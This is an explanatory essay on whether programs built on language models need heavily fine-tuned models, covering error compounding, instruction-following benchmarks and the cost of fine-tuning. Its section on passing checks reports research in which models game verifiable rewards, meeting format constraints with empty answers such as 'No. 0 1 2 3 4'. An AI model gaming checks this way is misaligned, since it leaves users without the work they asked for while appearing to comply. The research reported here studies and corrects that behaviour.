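# Whether language-model programs need fine-tuned models to follow instructions reliably, and who can run quantised open models

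## Language-model programs and the case for needing fine-tuning

A language-model program is ordinary code that calls a language model repeatedly, passing text from one call to the next, to complete a task too large for a single request. For instance, a program can summarise a book by splitting it into pieces, having the model summarise each piece, and then having it summarise the summaries. Coding agents are also language-model programs, with more steps and more freedom to act.

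Language-model programs may work only with models that large companies have trained heavily to follow instructions. Everyone who builds a program would then depend on those companies, which could supervise how people use the models. Developers could avoid both the dependence and the supervision if the programs also worked with a model that anyone can download and run on modest hardware.

### Weights, prompts and kinds of model

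A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Most of these numbers are weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes of the network. The weights change during training but not during ordinary use.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time. The prompt is the text that a user or a program supplies at the start, and a call is one prompt with its reply.

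Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of text. Any further training of its weights is fine-tuning, which developers call "post-training". They usually release the fine-tuned model as the "instruct" or "chat" version.

Whether a model is open or hosted is a separate question from whether it is fine-tuned, and developers of open models often publish both a base version and a fine-tuned version. Anyone can download an open model's weights, though the licence may restrict their use. "Open source" is a stricter label that also covers things such as training data and source code, and people still disagree about which parts a developer must publish to earn it. A hosted model's weights stay on a company's servers, and users send prompts and receive text over the internet.

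### The same request to a base model and a fine-tuned model

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of the base model GPT-3, and compared the two. OpenAI reported asking both models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 returned four similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth.

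GPT-3's reply is a reasonable guess at how a document might continue. A line like that could easily come from a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model predicts the pattern "if this was text on a random webpage."

People who use a base model for a task write prompts that look like the beginning of the document they want. For a long essay, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) suggests a prompt that begins "This is a 1000 word essay on" and names the subject, instead of an instruction to write one. Fine-tuning makes this unnecessary. In the simplest version, developers train the model on dialogues in which one label precedes the user's words and another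 precedes the reply. The model still predicts text, but it has learned that an answer follows the second label.

The other common technique is to put worked examples in the prompt. These in-context examples guide the model without changing its weights. Researchers still need them for recent base models. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how people and models describe abstract concepts, asked models to list four properties of a concept. With one example in the prompt, more than half of the base models' replies did not contain four properties that the researchers' software could read, so the researchers moved to three examples. The examples also influenced the answers. When the researchers chose the two extra examples to stress one kind of property, the base models' replies shifted towards that kind by about 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 for the fine-tuned versions. *Instruction-Tuned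 Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave its base model three question-and-answer pairs because base models did not reliably follow the instruction without examples.

### A program built on a base model

*Large Language Model Programs* (Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2023) describes the idea in general terms. The programmer breaks a task into steps that the model can manage. Ordinary code, in a language such as Python, then runs the steps in order, reads each reply and writes the next prompt. The code tracks the task's progress, and each call contains only what its step needs. This gets around the limit on how much text a model can take in at once and lets the programmer test each step separately.

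*SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses "scaffold" and "harness" for everything in an agent that is fixed code or text rather than model output: the standing instructions, the code that carries out the model's requests to open a file or run a command, and the code that extracts the final answer. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, defines a scaffold as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine, and excludes fine-tuning from the term.

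Schlag's group built their example program on OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter base model from Meta, which they found "struggles to follow instructions." The program answers yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether the members of The Police could perform lawful arrests. It can draw on a large set of paragraphs, but most are irrelevant and there are far too many to fit in one prompt.

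The first step is to find the paragraphs relevant to a question. The researchers initially gave the model examples and asked it whether a given paragraph was relevant, but OPT-175B scored only 53.33% on a test where guessing scores 50%. Fine-tuned models did not do much better. InstructGPT scored 55.67%, and Tk-Instruct, a smaller model trained on a wide range of written tasks, scored 61.60%. The researchers then switched to code that put each paragraph before the question and measured the probability the model assigned to the question. Ranking the paragraphs by this probability put the right one first out of 100 in 79% of cases and in the top five in 93%.

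The second job is to reason from the paragraphs that remain. For each paragraph, the code gives the model the question, the reasoning so far and that paragraph, and the model writes a possible next step. The code then scores the resulting chains of reasoning, extends the best one in the same way, and repeats this until a chain reaches an answer. If none does within the step limit, the code compares the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no".

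The score uses the average negative log-likelihood of a step, written NLL, which is low when the model finds the text probable. For a step S, a question Q and a paragraph P, the code computes two differences:

Δ_P = NLL(S given Q and P) − NLL(S given Q)

Δ_Q = NLL(S given Q and P) − NLL(S given P)

A negative Δ_P means that the paragraph made the step more probable, so the step probably draws on the evidence. A negative Δ_Q means that the question made the step more probable, so the step is probably on topic. The code picks the step with the lowest sum of the two values. An earlier version, which scored steps by their NLL alone, tended to favour phrases copied directly from a paragraph.

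On the question about the band The Police, the best first step listed the members' names, taken from a paragraph about them. The second step, based on another paragraph about the band, was that they are not police officers. The third, based on a paragraph about who may arrest people, was that they could not perform lawful arrests, so the program answered no.

The reasoning part was tested on 918 questions whose evidence covered every step. OPT-175B scored 50.33% when it answered directly and 60.11% when it wrote out its reasoning in a single call (chain of thought). The program scored 66.41% without any fine-tuning, a gain reported as 6.4% in the abstract. The cruder scoring rule had already reached 65.98%, so the two differences added less than half a point. The single-call baseline also seems to have worked without the paragraphs, in which case some of the gain comes from having the evidence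 and not from the search. When given the necessary facts, the model scored about 81%.

This program gives the model few instructions. Its filter contains none, and its search mostly has the model continue a pattern set by examples. Most later programs are built from plain requests instead.

### Spring 2023

On 30 March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a games and software company, released Auto-GPT. According to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, the program takes a goal from the user, uses OpenAI's models to split it into subtasks, and works through them without a person prompting each step. DirectIndustry (2023) quoted an interview in which Richards said Auto-GPT turned a model that was "essentially an advanced auto-complete" into an independent agent.

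Seth Herd (2023), in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, argued that this kind of loop adds things a bare model lacks, such as a memory of the task and a way to check progress towards the goal. A similar program, Baby AGI, had taken about three days to write, with GPT-4 writing the code. Herd called the existing agents limited and error-prone but expected an internet full of them within a year. In a later comment, Herd said progress had been somewhat slower than that, mainly because models reasoned step by step less well than expected until developers trained them specially for it, and because agents had trouble reading web pages without vision.

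Beren Millidge gave the most developed account of what these programs were in *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers*, a blog post from April 2023. The post compares the whole system to a computer that runs on text. The model is the processor, the prompt is the working memory, a searchable store of documents is the disk, and the code that chains the calls together is the program. Each call to the model performs one operation, such as "summarise this".

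Millidge pointed out that language models are less reliable than the processors they are being compared to. A processor does the same thing every time, but the same prompt can produce different text on different runs, and the quality changes with the prompt's wording. Even a request for a summary has many acceptable answers and some bad ones. Engineers can build many layers of software on a processor because they trust every operation underneath. Millidge thought that individual calls to language models would have to become much more reliable before anyone could do the same with them.

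A commenter suggested that people had not built such programs on GPT-3, which had been available for some time, because a single prompt already held enough text to do many useful things, so there was little need to chain calls. Millidge argued instead that GPT-3's reliability and instruction following were "just too bad for this to work appreciably", and that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, had broken through some kind of barrier. He added that people had also had little time, since ChatGPT came out only a little over a year after GPT-3 became widely accessible.

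This was a guess in a comment thread, and it leaves the cause of the barrier open. GPT-4 was a more powerful model than the original GPT-3, and it had also gone through fine-tuning. (Where the post credits the "base LLM" with the new reliability, it means the model at the core of the program, not a base model in the sense used here.)

### The argument for dependence

The argument that program builders need the large developers takes Millidge's barrier and puts it down to fine-tuning. It runs as follows.

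1. A language-model program works only if nearly every call does as the prompt tells it.
2. Large developers get models to do this by heavy fine-tuning.
3. A base model with a good prompt does not do it.
4. Code around the model cannot make up the difference.

Therefore, people who build language-model programs depend on the large developers.

The first premise rests on how errors compound across calls. Suppose a program makes 50 model calls, each call independently succeeds 98% of the time, and a single failure ruins the result. The whole run then succeeds with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. A model that seems dependable in conversation could therefore be too unreliable for such a program.

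The natural evidence for the second and third premises is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. The people OpenAI paid to rate replies preferred InstructGPT's to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3's prompt began with text meant to get it to follow instructions. They also preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

The fourth premise goes further than Millidge's post, which listed better prompts and heavy layers of error correction among the ways to make calls more reliable. A defender of the premise can answer that a program can often check a model's output only by calling a model again. A model that misreads instructions may also misread the instruction to check, and repeat its mistake.

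Millidge had already sketched the kind of market this conclusion implies. Companies such as OpenAI occupy the place that Intel and other big chip-makers held in the computer industry. Training a leading model is very expensive and writing a program on top of it is cheap, so there would be a few suppliers and many programmers. Changing supplier is easy in theory, but programs accumulate prompts and workarounds that suit one model, which makes switching harder.

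### The rejoinder from open models

One reply is compatible with all four premises, which show at most that a program needs a fine-tuned model. They establish dependence on the large developers only if nobody else can supply such a model, or if builders can reach one only through a developer's servers. Open models put both conditions in doubt. When a developer publishes the weights of a fine-tuned model, others can use it without repeating the expensive work, and people who download a base model can try to fine-tune it themselves. Hardware is less of an obstacle than it might seem, since hobbyists were already running a 4-bit version of Meta's LLaMA on laptops in March 2023. On this reply, open models small enough for modest hardware end the dependence.

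Running programs on downloaded weights would also end the developer's control over how the model is used. When OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its servers, it said it would keep reviewing customers' applications before they went live, filtering unsafe output and monitoring for misuse. These safeguards work because every call passes through the company's machines. A program that runs on downloaded weights sends the company nothing, and its owner can retrain the model to remove the developer's restraints. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists tampering and use without oversight among the risks of open models. It also puts open models only 3 to 12 months behind the most capable ones.

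## What it means to follow instructions reliably

The first premise, that nearly every call must follow its prompt, doesn't specify how reliable a call has to be. That depends on how many calls the program makes and what happens when one goes wrong.

### From one call to a whole program

If n independent calls each succeed with probability p and any failure makes the program fail, the program succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per call, a program of 100 calls succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds about 90% of the time. For the program to succeed 95% of the time, each call must succeed with probability 0.95^(1/100), or about 99.95%, which allows roughly one failure in 2,000 calls.

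| Success per call | 10 calls | 100 calls | 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.95% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) solves the formula for n, the number of calls a program can make before its success rate drops to a chosen level s: n = ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the success rate of a single call. For a program success rate of 50%, n is about 69 if each call succeeds 99% of the time, and about 693 if each succeeds 99.9% of the time. This improvement of less than one percentage point would barely show on a test of single calls, but it makes the feasible program ten times as long.

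This could also explain the barrier that Millidge thought GPT-4 had broken through. Even if individual calls improve gradually, programs built from many calls can go from almost always failing to usually working over a small range of p.

### Correlated failures and repair

The assumption of independence greatly affects the result. If a program's 100 calls all fail on the same 1% of inputs and succeed on the rest, the program succeeds 99% of the time instead of 37%. If one call always fails and the other 99 never do, the calls still succeed 99% of the time on average, but the program never works.

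*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) distinguishes systematic errors, such as those from gaps in a model's knowledge, which are similar on every attempt, from errors that vary between attempts. It argues that the independence formula is a loose bound for models that read back over their own output. Reading back can also cause errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that success per step does not stay constant over a long task, and *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) attributes part of the decline to models conditioning on what they have already written, including their mistakes.

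The program can also cause correlated failures. Long-running agents often replace earlier text with a summary to save room in the prompt. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes research in which the summary silently dropped safety rules from the start of the task. Any later call can then break those rules, however well the model follows the instructions it still has.

A program can also recover from some failures. If it catches and repairs nine failures in ten, the success rate of each call rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the 100-call program succeeds in 90% of runs. *LEAD* (2026) treats the lack of recovery as the main bottleneck in long tasks, where accuracy falls quickly even when each step is simple. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* reports a more encouraging result on a 196-step computation of MD5, a function that turns data into a short fingerprint. A single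 wrong bit spoils the answer, but repeating individual operations and taking the most common result made the arithmetic reliable. Such techniques also matter for the fourth premise.

So the first premise holds for long programs in which nothing catches errors, but it is too strong for many others. A short program, or one whose output somebody checks, can work with a much less reliable model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of coding assistants, which became widely used despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the output before it takes effect.

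### How IFEval scores instruction following

Researchers measure several things that could serve as the formula's single p. A model with a high average success rate can still fail when someone repeats the request, rewords it or adds a second constraint.

The usual test of average success is IFEval, which *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced. It has 541 prompts containing 25 types of constraint that ordinary code can check. One prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep, and the code counts the words but does not check whether the advice is good.

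IFEval produces four scores: a prompt-level and an instruction-level score, each with a strict and a loose version. The prompt-level score counts a reply as correct only if it meets every constraint in the prompt, while the instruction-level score counts each constraint separately. A reply that meets two of three constraints therefore gets zero on the first and two thirds on the second. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) illustrates the difference between strict and loose scoring with a reply that begins "Sure, here is the answer:" and continues with correct JSON, a text format that code can read. The reply fails the strict test but passes the loose one.

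Which version matters for a program depends on its code. Code that accepts only JSON would fail on the friendly opening, though one more line of code could remove it. Researchers also use IFEval to measure how much quantisation reduces a model's ability to follow instructions.

### Rewording the request

By 2025, leading models scored close to the maximum on IFEval. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they still did so after small changes to the prompts. Each of the 541 original prompts was given nine variants. Three reworded the prompt, three added a harmless extra constraint, and three changed a detail, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400. A model passed a prompt only if it succeeded on the original and all nine variants.

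GPT-5 did best of the 46 models, passing 95.9% of the original prompts and 78.4% of the groups. Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model in the study, fell from 92.1% to 71.0%, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. Rewording alone lowered scores less than adding constraints or changing details. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B, raising a word limit from 600 to 610 made many replies fail.

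If GPT-5 succeeded on each version independently with probability 95.9%, it would pass about 66% of the groups. By the same calculation, Llama 3.3 would pass about 44%. Both did considerably better, so their failures must cluster on particular prompts. The variants are probably harder than the originals on average, which would make the pass rates expected under independence even lower. Clustering is fairly good news for someone building a program, because a prompt that works on many inputs is less likely to fail on the next one than the model's average score suggests.

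Size does not explain all the differences between models. Llama 3.1 70B has the same number of parameters as Llama 3.3 70B but passed only 57.1% of the groups. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to how the developer trained the two models, which gives some support to the second premise.

### Repeating the same task

Rabanser and colleagues studied consistency in agents by testing 15 hosted models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). From the first, GAIA, they took 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, in which an agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. They kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

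The agents attempted each task five times in its original wording, and the researchers also wrote five paraphrases of every task. In further runs, they made tools fail with a probability of 20% or changed the names and formats that the tools used. They then computed twelve metrics in four groups:

- consistency, which covers whether the agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time
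- robustness to faults, changed formats and rewording
- predictability, or how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, which here means how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. The researchers report safety separately because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

The metric for consistent outcomes measures how much an agent's runs agree, whether they succeed or fail. The score for each task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, an agent scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

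Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Most models coped well with broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers merely reworded the task. The newest models handled rewording somewhat better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

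All 15 are fine-tuned models from the largest developers. By mid-2026, those developers' training had not made agents very consistent by these measures. However, the study used only one program for each benchmark, and other programs might have given different results.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, June 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. The study compared three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. It used five main benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added existing results from 71 hacking exercises.

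On the main benchmarks, each run could use 5 million to 30 million tokens, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each answer was right. On nearly all the benchmarks, a run succeeded if any of its answers was correct.

McFadyen and colleagues defined reliability as the share of successful runs on tasks that a model could solve, meaning those it had solved in at least two runs. Newer models were more reliable on every benchmark except HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where they found no clear change. The gains were largest on the harder tasks in the hacking exercises and two of the other benchmarks.

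The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose an older model fails a task in all five runs and a newer model solves it in three. On Rabanser's metric, consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.04. McFadyen's analysis excludes the task from the older model's reliability because that model never solved it, and gives the newer model 60%. If the newer model solved the task in all five runs, both measures would improve. Rabanser's overall score also includes steps, resources, rewording and confidence, which McFadyen's definition leaves out.

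The conditions also differed. A model with hundreds of attempts has many chances to recover from a mistake, especially when it gets feedback on which answers are wrong. When McFadyen and colleagues looked at runs without that feedback and counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench in particular, models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. McFadyen's figures are therefore a better guide to a coding agent that can run tests and try again, while Rabanser's are a better guide to a program that acts on each result immediately.

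Models are inconsistent on easy questions too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and at least one of several tries succeeded for every family. When these models had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants, their average score dropped to 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%.

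Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong at least once in four attempts. Because the exam concentrates on these weak spots, the November 2026 result does not mean that leading models fail one simple request in seven. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a program that handles only text would avoid most of these failures.

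### Meeting every constraint at once

Programs often give a model many instructions at once. A coding agent, for example, receives standing instructions from its developers, a request from the user, rules in the project's files and descriptions of the tools it may use. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 such coding tasks. Each task had a checklist of, on average, about 33 yes-or-no items, and three language models judged whether the agent had complied with each applicable item.

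The models complied with 80% to 86% of individual items, but with the whole checklist on only 10% to 28% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on both measures, at 85.6% and 28.1%. If it had faced 33 independent items with an 85.6% chance of complying with each, it would have completed fewer than 1% of the checklists. It actually completed about as many as it would have with eight independent items, so the failures again cluster in certain tasks, although some of the difference comes from items that did not apply in a given run.

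The checklists cover how an agent works as well as what it produces, so an agent can finish the job while ignoring a rule about how to do it. Whether that matters depends on the rule. A builder may not care about a breach of style but care very much if the agent runs a command it was told not to run.

The surrounding program also affected compliance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16.7% of the checklists when it ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 4.4% inside another agent, Kilo. When Ding and colleagues told four of the models which items they had missed on partly failed tasks, the share of completed checklists rose by 7 to 17 percentage points. Models can therefore fix some failures if the program can detect them.

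In *COMPLEXIF*, published in November 2026, Xu, Chen and colleagues varied the number of constraints directly. Their benchmark includes 1,245 conversations in which a user sets one, two or three constraints on the format of the final reply, and code checks the result. To make sure the tasks were possible, they kept only those that a strong model had solved in at least one of eight attempts.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 14 models, meeting every constraint on 48.4% of tasks. The average was 25.1%. On average, the models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, so each extra constraint cut the pass rate by about 39%. The models met between 33% and 40% of individual constraints however many a task had, so the constraints did not get harder as their number grew. The pass rates for two and three constraints are higher than they would be if the models met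 each constraint independently, which even at 40% per constraint would give only 16% and about 6%.

These scores are far below those on IFEval, mainly because the constraints are more demanding. Some require a particular word at an exact position in the text. On a second set of tasks, with instructions such as keeping to a persona, the models followed 90.6% of the instructions. Those tasks had 6.8 instructions on average, and the models followed all of them on between 53.0% and 76.5% of tasks. A model's p therefore depends on what the program asks for. A builder can raise it by asking for something simpler or by splitting a prompt with many instructions into several calls, though every added call is another chance to fail.

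Writing out reasoning before replying improved results on the format tasks more than using a larger model did. It raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B, an open model, from 22.3% to 37.6%, though replies grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. Without reasoning, moving from the 4-billion-parameter version to the 27-billion one added only about 7 percentage points. The best open model in the main comparison, Qwen3.6 27B, matched Anthropic's hosted Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 on these tasks, even though Xu and colleagues ran it without reasoning and the Claude models with it.

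## What fine-tuning consists of and how much large developers do

The second premise is that large developers get models to follow prompts by fine-tuning them heavily. Fine-tuning usually means training the base model to imitate example replies, to write replies that people prefer, and to pass checks that software can run.

### Training on example replies

Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of an instruction and a good reply. Training adjusts the weights to make each token of the reply more probable, given the instruction and the tokens before it. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, gives the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce. For an instruction I and a reply made of the tokens C_1 to C_n, it is:

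L = −[log P(C_1 | I) + log P(C_2 | I, C_1) + … + log P(C_n | I, C_1, …, C_{n−1})]

A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if the model gave it 10%. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of prediction as pretraining, but on different text and with the loss covering only the reply, so the model practises writing answers and not instructions.

Researchers disagree about how many pairs a model needs. Shi describes collections of more than a million examples and work that used about 1,000 carefully chosen ones. Both sides agree that the examples should be varied and that the base model must already be good.

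### Training on preferences

An example reply shows the model one acceptable answer but not what would make another answer worse. Preference training adds this information. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and a person judges which are better.

Developers can use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt x and a reply y and returns a score r(x, y). If people preferred reply y_w to reply y_l, the loss for that pair is:

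−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first reply. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write replies with high scores. In this stage the model writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The quantity to maximise is:

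r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the earlier model. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so both replies can become less likely during training. Developers often add the supervised loss on the preferred reply to prevent this.

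### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the first two kinds of training to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example replies for about 13,000 prompts and ranked between four and nine of the model's replies for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs for the reward model. The reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts from customers and needed no further human labels.

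The contractors preferred even the smallest InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. They chose the largest InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. A good prompt improved GPT-3 noticeably, supervised fine-tuning improved it more, and preference training improved it even more.

The kind of data mattered more than the amount. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks written as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Both models did slightly worse than the one trained only on the contractors' roughly 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering, which dominate such collections, made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Customers mostly wanted the model to write something or suggest ideas.

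These results support the premise that fine-tuning improves instruction following, because the compared models started from the same base model. They are weaker evidence about reliability, because a reply can win a comparison without meeting every condition in the prompt, and contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3, but Ouyang and colleagues noticed that it did worse when a prompt contained several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

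The whole process took much less computing than pretraining. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second), about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The supervised stage alone took 4.9.

### Turning a constraint into a reward

Suppose a prompt asks for advice on sleeping better and adds "answer in exactly three bullet points". A few lines of Python can check the reply by counting the lines that begin with a bullet, so nobody needs to judge whether it meets the constraint. The code returns 1 if there are three and 0 otherwise, and this number can serve as the reward. Developers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

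Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built a training set by taking prompts from a public collection, attaching one or more constraints to each, and excluding contradictory combinations. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The model wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and code scored them all.

The training algorithm compares each reply's reward with the average for its group. If four of the 16 replies have exactly three bullet points, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the four successful replies, which score 0.75 above the average, more likely and the other 12, which score 0.25 below it, less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

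With n constraints, a simple version of the reward is the share that the reply meets:

r = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n) / n, where each v is 1 or 0

If the prompt also sets a limit of 100 words, a reply with three bullets and 120 words scores 0.5.

Pyatkin and colleagues applied this to Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had already gone through supervised and preference training. Its score on IFEval rose from 81.1 to 92.2. They also wrote a test, IFBench, with 58 constraints that are not in IFEval, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. On IFBench, the model's score rose from 25.5 to 44.6.

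In mid-2025, leading models scored above 80% on IFEval but below 50% on IFBench, although both tests work the same way. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints. Performance also depended on the numbers used in training. For example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on the full range. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt improved scores on both tests, even though the tests' prompts contain at most three. Fine-tuning therefore teaches some general skill at following constraints, but models remain best at the kinds they were trained on.

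Code can't check some instructions, such as a request for a friendly tone. *VerIF* (2025) combines code that checks constraints like length with a language model that judges style and content. A model trained with both scored 84.5% on IFEval. Training without the code checks gave a score of 76.2%, and training without the judge gave 74.7%. On CFBench, another instruction-following test, leaving out the judge lowered the score by 13 points, while leaving out the code checks made almost no difference.

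### Passing the check without answering the question

The bullet-counting code would give full marks to three bullets unrelated to sleep. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that models do something similar in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. When a request also required exactly five numbers in the reply, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Three language models rated how well this reply answered the request and gave it 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the same model's answer without the constraint.

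Yoon and colleagues found that leading models that met more constraints on IFBench tended to give worse answers, although all of them answered well when the constraint was absent. They also compared versions of models in the open Olmo 3 family from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version met more constraints but gave worse answers.

They then trained models in five configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Rewarding only passed checks raised the average IFBench score from 27.0 to 44.9 but lowered the quality of the answers from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Their alternative, CALIF, also considers how probable a reply is given the request alone. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without, and the probabilities of these two replies set a lower and an upper limit. A reply that passes a check earns a small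 bonus if its probability falls between the limits, and nothing at all if it is above the upper limit. They set the upper limit because models otherwise learned to repeat predictable phrases. CALIF raised the IFBench score only to 34.6 but did not lower quality, which was 4.59 after training.

So some of the measured progress in instruction following came from models satisfying the constraint instead of fulfilling the request. This is a particular problem for language-model programs, because the code that receives the reply often checks only its format, so a reply of three empty bullets would pass the check and go on to the next call.

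### How much compute fine-tuning takes

The most detailed public figures are for Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. It comes in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and in two main fine-tuned versions. Instruct gives short, direct answers, and Think writes out its reasoning before answering. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) that each stage took. The table gives totals of these figures for the final training runs.

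| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 244,000 | 6,600 | 2.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 244,000 | 12,500 | 4.9% |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 1,103,000 | 25,200 | 2.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 1,103,000 | 114,600 | 9.4% |

The share for the Instruct models is only a little higher than InstructGPT's 1.6%. The share for the larger Think model was much higher, and almost all of it went to reinforcement learning. Its practice replies averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the processors that updated its weights were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for new replies. Excluding the stage the two versions share, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Think model used 17 times as much energy as fine-tuning its Instruct counterpart.

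Final runs are a small part of the work, however, because developers first try many settings, data mixtures and methods, and some runs fail. These experiments took 82% of Olmo 3's 8.3 million GPU-hours. Including them raises fine-tuning's share of the project from about 9% to 21%. At the $2 per GPU-hour that the Olmo team uses in its cost estimate, that 21% comes to about $3.6 million.

Even this leaves out the computing used to prepare the data. The institute used another 4.9 million GPU-hours, on less powerful chips, to have models write fine-tuning examples and to remove prompts that were too easy to be useful for training. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this work emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than all the final training runs combined.

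The boundary with pretraining has also become less clear. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that deliberately includes instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for fine-tuning. The table counts this stage as part of the base model. A recent base model may therefore have been trained on many more examples of instructions followed by answers than GPT-3 was.

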